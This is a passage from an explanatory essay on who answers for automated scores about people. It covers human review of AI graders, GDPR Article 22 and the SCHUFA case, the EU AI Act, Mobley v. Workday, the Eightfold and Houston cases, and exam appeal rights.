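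When many people contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to tell who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computer systems in the 1990s.

The essay would have scored 11 if the criterion had been clear, or if the judge had noticed the paragraph but the criterion had stayed unclear. The applicant would have failed either way, so the rubric's author and the judge's maker can each truthfully say that their own mistake made no difference. The official can add that the rules left no choice. It is more useful to ask what each of them had a duty to do.

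| Contributor | Duty | Breached here? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric author | Write criteria that competent graders read the same way, and try them on sample answers | Yes, if a trial would have exposed the ambiguity |
| Judge's maker | Report the judge's known weaknesses and the uses it was tested for | No, if it gave fair warning |
| Operator (the contractor) | Compare the judge with human graders on similar essays before relying on it | Yes |
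| Official | Apply the cut-off equally, and get a second reading of essays close to it | Only if the official had the authority to ask for one |

The judge's own error has no row because a program has no duties. The people who built the judge and chose to run it have to account for its mistakes. If the college's rules forbid a second reading, whoever wrote them has to defend a cut-off that treats 11 and 12 as reliably different.

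Reusing old material can create new duties. The pylint tests were adequate for their author's own repair, but the benchmark's organizers had a duty to check them before using them to grade other people's repairs.

Some errors will remain even if everyone does their duty. Suppose the contractor had tested the judge properly and found that it fails 2% of applicants who deserve to pass, and the college had reasonably accepted that rate. Among 5,000 deserving applicants, the judge would wrongly fail about 100, and nobody would have breached a duty in the table. Someone therefore needs a further duty to find and correct the remaining errors, whoever caused them. The college is the obvious choice, because it decided to rely on the scores and only it can reverse a rejection. It would answer to applicants for the whole score and separately take up any faults with the contractor and the rubric's author.

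When an organization is answerable, individuals can hide behind the group, a risk Thompson also saw in collective responsibility. The board should therefore still ask who skipped the test, and the college needs records to answer. Nagl recommends logging the versions of the rubric and the judge, the instructions, the judge's original proposal, and every change a person made, with the reason. A written rubric also helps because it establishes in advance who is accountable for choosing what earns credit. These arrangements can make someone responsible for every duty, although some errors will still be nobody's fault.

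### The argument from human approval

Many organizations take a simpler view, that a person approves every score and therefore answers for it. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), an engineering teacher compares AI grading tools to a new teaching assistant and adds, "I still review and make final grading decisions." Students asked another teacher in the study whether a grade was accurate and what it meant, so at least some of these teachers had to explain the scores they approved.

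The argument depends on four premises:

1. The reviewer can recognize a wrong score.
2. The reviewer has the time and authority to change it.
3. The reviewer judges the answer independently of the score shown.
4. The reviewer answers to someone.

**Recognizing a wrong score** is difficult when experts disagree about the right one, as the 17 US law professors did. Confident, well-written answers make it harder, and the Polish exam committee at first found the failed judgments convincing. Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether law examiners catch a confidently wrong grade proposed by a model. When researchers reviewed the largest disagreements between a model and professors on US law exams, they found mistakes by both. This suggests that people can find errors when a large disagreement shows them where to look, but a reviewer who sees only one plausible score doesn't have that clue.

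Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates the marking workload for a class of 50 students who each write 1,500 words. Reading every essay once and writing 200 words of feedback on each comes to 85,000 words. At 250 words a minute, the reading alone takes an instructor five hours. A reviewer with one hour for the whole class could read about 300 words of each essay.

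Seeing a proposed mark may not make marking much faster. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, had examiners re-mark exam scripts, some with the first examiner's marks and comments visible and some without. They marked five or six scripts an hour either way. These examiners had instructions to mark the scripts again, and just approving a score is presumably quicker. But an employer who expects approval to save most of the marking time probably expects reviewers to skip most of the reading. Reviewers also lack real authority if they must justify every change but can approve a score with one click.

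Two known tendencies threaten independence. Anchoring pulls a person's judgment toward a number they have already seen, whatever its source. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

Vidal Rodeiro's results are consistent with strong anchoring on the original marks. On 200 Classical Greek scripts marked out of 60, senior examiners gave exactly the original mark 17% of the time when they couldn't see it and 50% when they could. On 200 English scripts marked out of 40, senior examiners' marks averaged 3.2 above the originals when they marked blind and about 0.7 above when they could see the originals. Each script was re-marked once blind and once with the original marks visible, so differences between the scripts can't explain these gaps.

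Vidal Rodeiro also offers a more favorable reading, that the first examiner's comments may have pointed out features the second would otherwise have missed. The original examiners had also gone through the full quality checks of a live exam, while the re-markers had only a short meeting, so following the original marks may sometimes have improved accuracy. But a reviewer who tends to follow the first mark will tend to do so even when it is wrong.

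In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether the source of a score matters. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong because the fair mark was either 8 or 2. The teachers could easily work out the fair mark, since they also had a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to be told that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI system.

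| Fair mark | Average distance from it, "colleague" label | Average distance from it, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (suggestion too harsh) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| 2 (suggestion too generous) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the suggestion unchanged would be 3 points away. When the mark was too harsh, teachers therefore removed a little over half of the error if they thought the mark was a colleague's and a little under half if they thought it was an AI's. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label, using a statistical model that adjusts for differences between teachers. The simple averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

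The size of the uncorrected error matters more for the argument than the effect of the label. Even with an easy task and full authority over the mark, the average teacher left a large part of a three-point error in place. Anchoring may not explain all of it, because every teacher saw a suggested mark, and some may have disagreed with the official fair mark. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seemed more competent to teachers, but this explanation is weak because the teachers gave their opinions of the grader after choosing a mark, and the paper also reports that they rated the AI below the human colleague.

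People sometimes give machine predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists did this with AI predictions, which did not improve their results on average. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people also responded too little to AI predictions, but put in less effort when the AI was confident. An operator therefore can't assume that its reviewers will defer to a grader or resist it, and has to measure what they do.

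Replacing the person with a second model doesn't guarantee independence either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared the scores LLM judges gave when they were and weren't shown an earlier low score, and reported that seeing earlier scores made the judges less independent.

**Answering to someone.** A reviewer's approval creates accountability only if some person or body can question it. If nobody checks approved scores, a reviewer can approve all of them without consequences. After a scandal, the reviewer may instead take the blame for a system that other people designed.

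Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a human operator who has limited control but takes the blame to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it. Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Elish argues that the operators' mistakes alone don't explain the accident. A reviewer who approves a wrong score after seeing only the score and the judge's fluent explanation is in a similar position.

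*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that most people cannot do the oversight they require. It argues that requiring it anyway creates a false sense of security and helps agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Green proposes that agencies instead justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review. A college that followed this proposal would test its human reviewers as well as its automated grader.

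### When human review works

Reviewers can miss errors and still make scores more accurate. The teachers in the Greek experiment removed roughly half of the error in harsh marks. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) found that ordinary review, in which the reviewer sees the first marks, came closer to the estimated true score than a single blind re-mark did. Two blind re-marks, with a procedure for resolving differences, came closest. Ofqual estimated the true score by averaging independent blind marks, which may have favored the blind methods, so the fact that ordinary review still beat a single blind re-mark is fairly good evidence in its favor.

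People can also add information that the grader lacks. In the radiology experiment, information about the patient's circumstances improved performance. A teacher may know that a student missed the lessons on a topic, though whether this should affect the mark depends on what the mark is for. A law examiner may recognize a sound argument that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric.

Reviewers judge more independently when they grade before seeing the automated score. Nagl recommends that examiners form their own view before they see the model's grade. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 11 teaching assistants received AI drafts of feedback only after they had finished grading, so the drafts could not influence the grades. Recording the reviewer's first mark before revealing the automated score would let an auditor see how often reviewers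 then changed their marks, and in which direction.

This takes as long as marking by hand, so most operators will want to review only some answers. Answers near a cut-off are an obvious choice. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), AI and human totals on handwritten university exams correlated at 0.97, but the AI's were 0.68 marks higher on average. That makes little difference to most students but can change the grade of someone close to a boundary, where the study recommends against letting AI replace instructors. But reviewing only those answers would miss the largest errors. If the cut-off is 12 and the judge gives 6 to an essay that deserves 15, nobody will look at it. An operator also needs to review a random sample and any answers on which graders disagree.

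Targeted review can save less work than operators hope. Nagl cites a calculus exam where people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined system matched human accuracy.

Reviewers should also know that the grader makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment on biased AI advice in which 93% of participants who had received such a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. Reports of noticing errors are weaker evidence than corrections. Operators can measure corrections by mixing deliberately wrong scores into the reviewers' work and removing those scores before they reach any candidate. Suppose reviewers correct 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40%, and the grader gets 500 of 10,000 real scores wrong. If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, about 300 will remain after review, and the operator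 should say so when it advertises that a person checks every score.

Reviewers can fairly answer for their decisions if they have enough time, form their own judgment, can change the score and must explain what they decide. The people who chose the rubric, the grader and the number of essays the college gives reviewers each hour answer for those choices, not the reviewers.

### Graders nobody can explain

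Some people argue that nobody can answer for an opaque grader, because answering for a score means explaining it. An LLM judge computes its verdict using billions of learned numbers, and even its developer usually can't trace why an essay got 10 points rather than 12. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued more generally that when a machine learns its behavior, the people who make and use it can't fully predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible.

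But people still chose the grader, tested it or failed to, and relied on its scores. In Bovens's definition, actors explain their own conduct, so the college has to explain why it used this grader for this exam, what it found in testing and why it considered the error rate acceptable. It can do this without understanding the grader's internal calculations. Exam boards already answer for human examiners, whose thinking they can't fully reconstruct either.

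A rejected applicant, however, wants to know about one essay, and an average error rate doesn't show whether that essay was graded correctly. The college can have an examiner grade it again and give reasons for the score on each criterion. This establishes whether the essay deserved the 10 points the judge gave it, which is probably what the applicant most wants to know, though it doesn't explain why the judge gave that score.

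The opacity argument is strongest when nobody can confidently regrade the answer, for example when an AI model writes a very long program or a proof that few people can follow. The operator then has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the grader's results on similar tasks with known answers.

Some opacity is also a choice. A vendor may keep the judge's instructions secret or change the model without notice, and the college can refuse to buy on those terms. When the opacity comes from the technology itself, a particular error can be less blameworthy because nobody could have foreseen it. But this opacity also gives the operator more reason to test the grader before relying on it, and if adequate testing is impossible, the operator has to justify using the grader at all.

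## Legal responsibility for scores about people

When someone challenges a score, the company that produced it often replies that its customer made the decision. The customer may reply that it can't explain the score because the company keeps its method secret. Whether either reply succeeds depends on which law applies and who counts as the decision-maker under it.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human involved.

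The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied Article 22 to scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal the factors it used or their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

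The CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions of Article 22. The first is that there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define this term, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. The second is that the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed because SCHUFA computed its scores automatically. The third is that the decision must affect the person significantly. The CJEU relied here on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. When a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

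The CJEU also considered what would follow if, as SCHUFA argued, only the bank made the decision. People are entitled to information about the logic of an automated decision, but OQ would have been unable to get it, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to provide it and the bank generally wouldn't have it.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions, even if nobody complains, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. The German court doubted that German law authorized SCHUFA's scoring, because the relevant statute regulates how companies use credit scores and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

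According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same SCHUFA score could be an automated decision if the bank receiving it always follows it, but only information if the bank also weighs income and savings. A vendor's legal position can therefore depend on how its customers use its scores, so it has good reason to ask them.

### An examiner who adopts a model's grade

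Suppose an LLM judge proposes a grade for a law exam and an examiner confirms it. A failing grade can keep a student out of a profession, so its effects are clearly significant. Nagl concludes that an examiner who adopts the proposal as it stands risks making a solely automated decision, because human involvement must be meaningful.

The CJEU didn't say how often a person must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it, and Nagl describes the standard for substantive review as unsettled. An examiner who confirms 196 of 200 proposals could be relying on the judge as the banks relied on the score, or could have read every script carefully and found that the judge was nearly always right. The university could distinguish the two cases by having examiners record their own grade before they see the proposal. The time they take is also informative, since 200 confirmations in an hour leave 18 seconds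 for each script.

If the grading counts as automated, the university needs one of the exceptions. Consent is doubtful when a student who refuses has no other way to take the exam. Necessity is hard to argue when examiners can grade the scripts themselves. The university would therefore be safest relying on legislation that authorizes automated grading and gives students safeguards, including a way to contest the result. Because exam answers are personal data, the university also needs a legal basis and a data-processing contract before it sends scripts to an outside model provider.

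In this example the university runs the judge and awards the grade, so it is responsible for both. An outside testing company is closer to SCHUFA's position. A university that rejects everyone with a TOEFL writing band below 4.5 draws strongly on ETS's score. For an applicant protected by the GDPR, ETS could then count as the decision-maker if its scoring was solely automated. It is doubtful that the scoring meets that condition, because human raters score some posts and check samples of others.

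National exam law can be stricter than the GDPR. Nagl reports that German examiners must personally read each script and evaluate it independently, although federal constitutional law doesn't forbid a second examiner from seeing the first one's grade. An examiner who only skims the scripts and confirms the grades proposed by an automated grader could therefore breach exam law, whether or not this also breaches Article 22 of the GDPR.

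### The EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions, while the EU AI Act mainly regulates the systems used in making them. The act classifies AI systems by intended use, and its high-risk uses include evaluating learning outcomes, filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A scoring engine and an LLM judge that mark the same exam are therefore both high-risk. A program that only compares answers with a fixed key probably doesn't count as AI under the act.

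The act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. These are their main duties for an exam grader.

| | Provider, such as a grading company | Deployer, such as a university |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, control the quality of training data and write technical documentation | If it is a public body, assess the effects on fundamental rights |
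| Accuracy | Make the system accurate and hard to manipulate | Follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use |
| Records | Build in logging | Keep the logs |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people with the authority to intervene |
| Candidates | Give the deployer the information it needs | Tell candidates about the system and explain its role on request |

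A university that trains its own scoring engine has the duties of both provider and deployer. A university can also become a provider without building anything, because Article 25 of the act places the provider's duties on anyone who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. If a law faculty writes a grading prompt for a chatbot whose developer never intended it for exams, the faculty, not the developer, would probably have to supply the risk management, documentation and evidence of accuracy, which few faculties are equipped to do.

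These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a later EU law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, a student with a wrong automated grade has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national exam law. Even afterwards, the AI Act will mostly involve companies and regulators, who can fine a provider or deployer. It doesn't give the student a right to compensation, whereas the GDPR lets people claim for damage caused by unlawful processing.

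Nagl notes an exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A university could rely on this exemption to compare an automated grader's grades with examiners' grades on old scripts. It would be much harder to call the work solely research if the automated grades counted towards students' degrees.

### Whether a tool that only proposes a grade escapes

Article 6(3) of the AI Act removes some systems from the high-risk class if they don't pose a significant risk of harm. For example, a system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment or checks work that a person has already finished. A vendor could argue that a system that proposes grades only prepares for a human assessment because the examiner decides the final grade.

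Nagl considers this argument unlikely to succeed because a proposed grade influences the examiner's decision. In the double-marking study of Greek scripts, senior examiners repeated the original mark far more often when they could see it, which supports Nagl's view. A program that turns handwriting into text before grading has a better claim to the exemption.

The act's preamble describes an exempt tool that checks whether any of a teacher's completed grades depart from the teacher's usual pattern. The same model could therefore be high-risk if it shows its own grade before the teacher has graded.

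A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated analysis or prediction of a person's performance at work. Many tools for screening applicants do this, so their vendors are unlikely to qualify. Grading one essay against a rubric is less clearly profiling. A vendor could argue that the system evaluates a text, while a student could reply that it evaluates the writer's ability.

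### Mobley v. Workday

The United States has no general law like Article 22 of the GDPR. People who challenge a score have to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as preventing discrimination.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting platform, and employers rejected every application. By Mobley's account, one rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued in 2023. Chang notes in *Algorithm as Agent* that the complaint named Workday but no employer. Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was neither.

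In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent when the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants or moving them on to an interview. The anti-discrimination statutes at issue define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. The complaint plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and that it did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. On this reasoning, a vendor whose model ranks applicants by its own standards might be an agent, but a vendor whose filter only removes applicants without a license the employer requires probably wouldn't be. The court agreed with Workday that it wasn't an employment agency, since Mobley hadn't adequately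 alleged that it finds workers for employers.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday about an imaginary vendor whose tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. The vendor knows this but the employers don't. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be, and Lin concluded that the word "agent" was there to close this gap. The CJEU had reasoned similarly about SCHUFA.

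At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers only whether they could support a case, so the ruling did not establish that Workday's tools discriminated. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley hadn't alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. The surviving federal claims concern disparate impact, where a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended that.

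Opacity also complicates the agency theory. An agent normally works under someone's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's models, so a vendor could argue that it is an independent contractor. Chang replies that employers still have the right to control the tool, since they can switch features off, override results or end the contract, and that an agent can exercise professional judgment that the employer doesn't direct. This answers the legal objection well, but in practice an employer that can't tell a ranking is biased has little reason to use any of these powers.

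The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and in April an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that the agency theory survives these changes because it is based on the statute's wording and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent". Applicants can still bring their own cases.

The age claim is more vulnerable. HR Dive reports that Workday cited decisions by two federal appeals courts that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Judge Lin allowed the claim, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday may still be able to raise the point in a later appeal.

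### Where the Workday case stands

In May 2025, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* let the age claim proceed for a nationwide group. Chang reports that Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people have joined the group.

The case grew again in June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin refused to dismiss California-law claims by people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday says its technology considers only qualifications and makes no hiring decisions.

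The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the court to dissolve the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The court hasn't yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone or whether Workday acted as an employer's agent.

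To belong to the group bringing age claims, a person must show that one of Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. In its latest arguments, Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. Each customer also chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them.

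Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens any inference that the software caused a particular rejection. It doesn't show that the features had no effect, because people who joined a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from both kinds of employer. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications advanced, with and without each feature. Workday points out that the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include ages, which makes this comparison difficult.

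Even if the vendor can be the employer's agent, an applicant's claim may fail for lack of records. According to experts cited in Claims Journal, there has been little litigation partly because many applicants don't know when an employer uses AI.

### The Eightfold case

Another lawsuit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a federal law that covers background reports on job applicants. On January 20, 2026, two applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose hiring platform allegedly gives people a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5. They claim that these scores and the accompanying profiles are consumer reports, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026).

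The classification matters because the FCRA imposes duties on both the company that produces a report and the employer that uses it. The company must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and must investigate disputed entries. The employer needs an applicant's written permission to obtain a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove discrimination, a major difference from Mobley's case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that Eightfold gave applicants no opportunity to correct mistakes.

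After the case reached federal court, Eightfold moved to dismiss it in April 2026. The company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Eightfold says the software analyzes information that consumers provide, but the plaintiffs allege that it also collects data from social media and other online sources.

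The case could depend on whether the platform uses outside information about applicants, which is disputed. A tool that only compares a submitted résumé with a job description looks like part of the employer's own hiring process, but a company that gathers outside information about applicants and sells assessments of them looks much more like a traditional background-check agency. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) describes labels such as "team player" and "introvert", which the platform allegedly attached to applicants before anyone at the employer had read their applications. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, which covers the first half of the year, treats the status of such scores under the FCRA as unsettled.

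### Houston's secret teacher scores

When a public body uses a score, the US Constitution may apply. The Houston school district rated its teachers partly with a statistical program from the software company SAS. The program estimated how much each teacher had added to students' test results by comparing the students' progress with their predicted progress. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS treated the program as a trade secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores.

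In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial. The government can't take away a protected interest, such as a continuing employment contract, without a fair procedure. In the court's view, teachers had no meaningful way to check that the program had calculated their scores correctly. A teacher could lose a job because of an undetected data-entry mistake or a fault in the code. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

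SAS wasn't a defendant, and the ruling didn't require it to reveal its code. The court reasoned that if a public employer's policy depends on a secret program that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district therefore couldn't use the vendor's secrecy to excuse its choice to rely on a score that its employees couldn't verify.

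The case settled without a trial later that year, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable. One district court's opinion doesn't bind other courts. The court rejected the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores were too arbitrary to use. The ruling concerned whether teachers could check a score, not whether it measured good teaching.

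The reasoning may not extend to students at public universities. Nagl notes that US courts tend to defer to the academic judgment of faculty. A university that let an LLM grade students without a professor's involvement would have less claim to that deference.

### State and city rules

Some US states and cities have written rules specifically for automated hiring decisions. California's rules, which took effect in October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Those records could help applicants find out what happened to their applications. According to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect*, a vendor may count as the employer's agent, so the rules already contain a version of the theory that Mobley is testing in federal law.

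Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring and has barred them from using it in a way that has a discriminatory effect. New York City has required an annual independent bias audit of certain hiring tools since 2023, and employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares how often a tool selects people, or how highly it scores them, by sex and by race or ethnicity. It doesn't check whether the scores are accurate, so a tool that scores everyone at random could do well.

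Colorado passed a broader act that imposes duties on both developers and deployers. In a suit brought by the AI company xAI, a federal court halted enforcement in April 2026 while it considered a request for a longer injunction.

### Vendor and user

These laws lead to quite different answers when a vendor's score results in a rejection.

| Law | Who answers for the decision | What vendor and user owe |
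|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The vendor, if the user draws strongly on its score; the user, for any automated decision of its own | A legal basis, safeguards and information about the logic, from whoever made the automated decision |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Both, for separate duties | The vendor owes a sound system; the user owes competent oversight |
| Federal discrimination law, as read in *Mobley* | The employer, and the vendor if it took part in the decision | Neither may unlawfully discriminate |
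| FCRA, if scores are consumer reports | The employer for the rejection, the vendor for the report | The vendor owes accuracy and investigation of disputes; the employer owes disclosure and a copy |
| Due process, as in Houston | The public body | The public body owes a fair procedure; the vendor owes the candidate nothing |

If only the organization using a grader is responsible for its scores, the person affected usually knows whom to hold responsible, because they know which employer or university rejected them. But that organization may not be able to find or fix a fault in the grader. The vendor can fix it for every customer at once, but it doesn't set the cut-off or decide whether anyone reads the applications. It is better to hold each responsible for what it controls, as the AI Act and the FCRA try to do. The Houston ruling adds the useful rule that an organization shouldn't base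 a serious decision on a score it can't check.

A contract between a vendor and a user can shift the cost of a lawsuit from one to the other. For example, an employer might require a vendor to cover any damages. Such a clause doesn't change what either of them owes the applicant.

### A wrong score outside these laws

Suppose a woman in Ohio applies for a job at a private company. The screening tool misreads "2016–present" on her résumé as "2016" and counts ten years of experience as less than one. It gives her 1 out of 5, and the recruiter opens only applications that score at least 4. She is well qualified, and a person who read her résumé would have noticed the mistake.

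If the tool makes this error equally often for all groups, federal discrimination law doesn't help her. If the error were more common with résumés in a foreign format, she might have a claim based on national origin, but she would need data on other applicants to prove it. Due process doesn't apply because the employer is private. The FCRA would give her the right to dispute the information, but only if the score is a consumer report, which Eightfold denies. The company might have a claim against the vendor for faulty software, but the contract between them probably gives her no rights.

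An applicant in the EU could have the date corrected, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. If the recruiter relied on the score as strongly as the banks relied on SCHUFA's, she could also contest the decision. In Ohio, it's possible that neither the vendor nor the employer would owe her an answer.

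## Appeals and rescoring

The applicant in Ohio can't do anything about the misread date because nobody has to tell her the score or the reason for it. A score is contestable if the person it concerns can learn the reasons for it, object to it, and get the answer reviewed by someone with the authority to change the score. Students need the reasons to judge whether a review is worth requesting, but if no review is available, even a student with a full explanation can only complain.

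### German examination law

In Germany, exams that control entry to a profession must meet all three conditions because the constitution protects people's freedom to choose an occupation. Nagl explains that examiners must give the candidate the essential reasons for a grade, though not a reason for every point. If the candidate raises specific objections, the same examiners must reconsider the grade themselves, and a written explanation of the first grade doesn't count as reconsidering it.

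Candidates can also go to court. Judges check in full whether the examiners marked a defensible answer as wrong. They mostly let the examiners decide how persuasive or well organized an answer is, and intervene only over faults such as an incomplete reading of the script or unequal standards. If a candidate argues consistently, and with weighty reasons, for a view that most lawyers reject, the examiner must not mark the conclusion as wrong but may give the answer fewer points than a better-argued one. Examiners also break the law if they deduct points again for an error that follows from an earlier one.

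Automated graders may have particular trouble with these rules. The LLM judges in the Thai bar-exam study never reproduced the minority reading, and Nagl found no study that had deliberately tested a grader of legal answers on defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. The duty to reconsider is also a problem when an examiner simply adopted a model's grade, because the examiner has no evaluation of their own to reconsider and running the model again would not supply one.

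### European rights to an explanation

EU law gives people a separate right to an explanation. Case C-203/22 (2025) concerned a person who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The person must be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

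For an exam, a useful explanation would include the criteria the grader marked as unmet and the rule that converted those marks into a grade. But this right to an explanation applies to solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so it doesn't help a student whose examiner considered a model's proposal but made their own decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers part of that gap by letting a student ask the university to explain what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them. Nagl lists this duty among those postponed to December 2027. The university might have to disclose that a model proposed 7 points and the examiner confirmed them, which would help the student argue that nobody evaluated the script independently. Article 86 gives only a right to an explanation, so the student still needs exam law, the university's own rules or the GDPR to get a new grade.

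### Academic judgment

US courts defer to academic judgment, but only within limits. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to overturn the dismissal of a student who had failed a medical exam. It said judges should override such a decision only if it departs so far from academic norms that the people responsible evidently did not exercise professional judgment. A student whose grade came from a model could argue that no one exercised professional judgment in assigning it.

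Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering matters of academic judgment. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that universities could lose this protection if they use AI to mark. The adjudicator's guidance limits academic judgment to matters on which an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. The adjudicator can investigate whether a person or an AI decided a mark, because that is a question of fact.

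Universities usually reply that an academic checks every mark the AI proposes. Wonkhe doubts that this is enough, citing the Greek experiment on teachers and Ofqual's warning that people reviewing AI marks may anchor on them. It also points to a dilemma in the Ofqual paper. The university saves no time if a person properly reviews every answer, but the mark is hardly that person's judgment if they don't.

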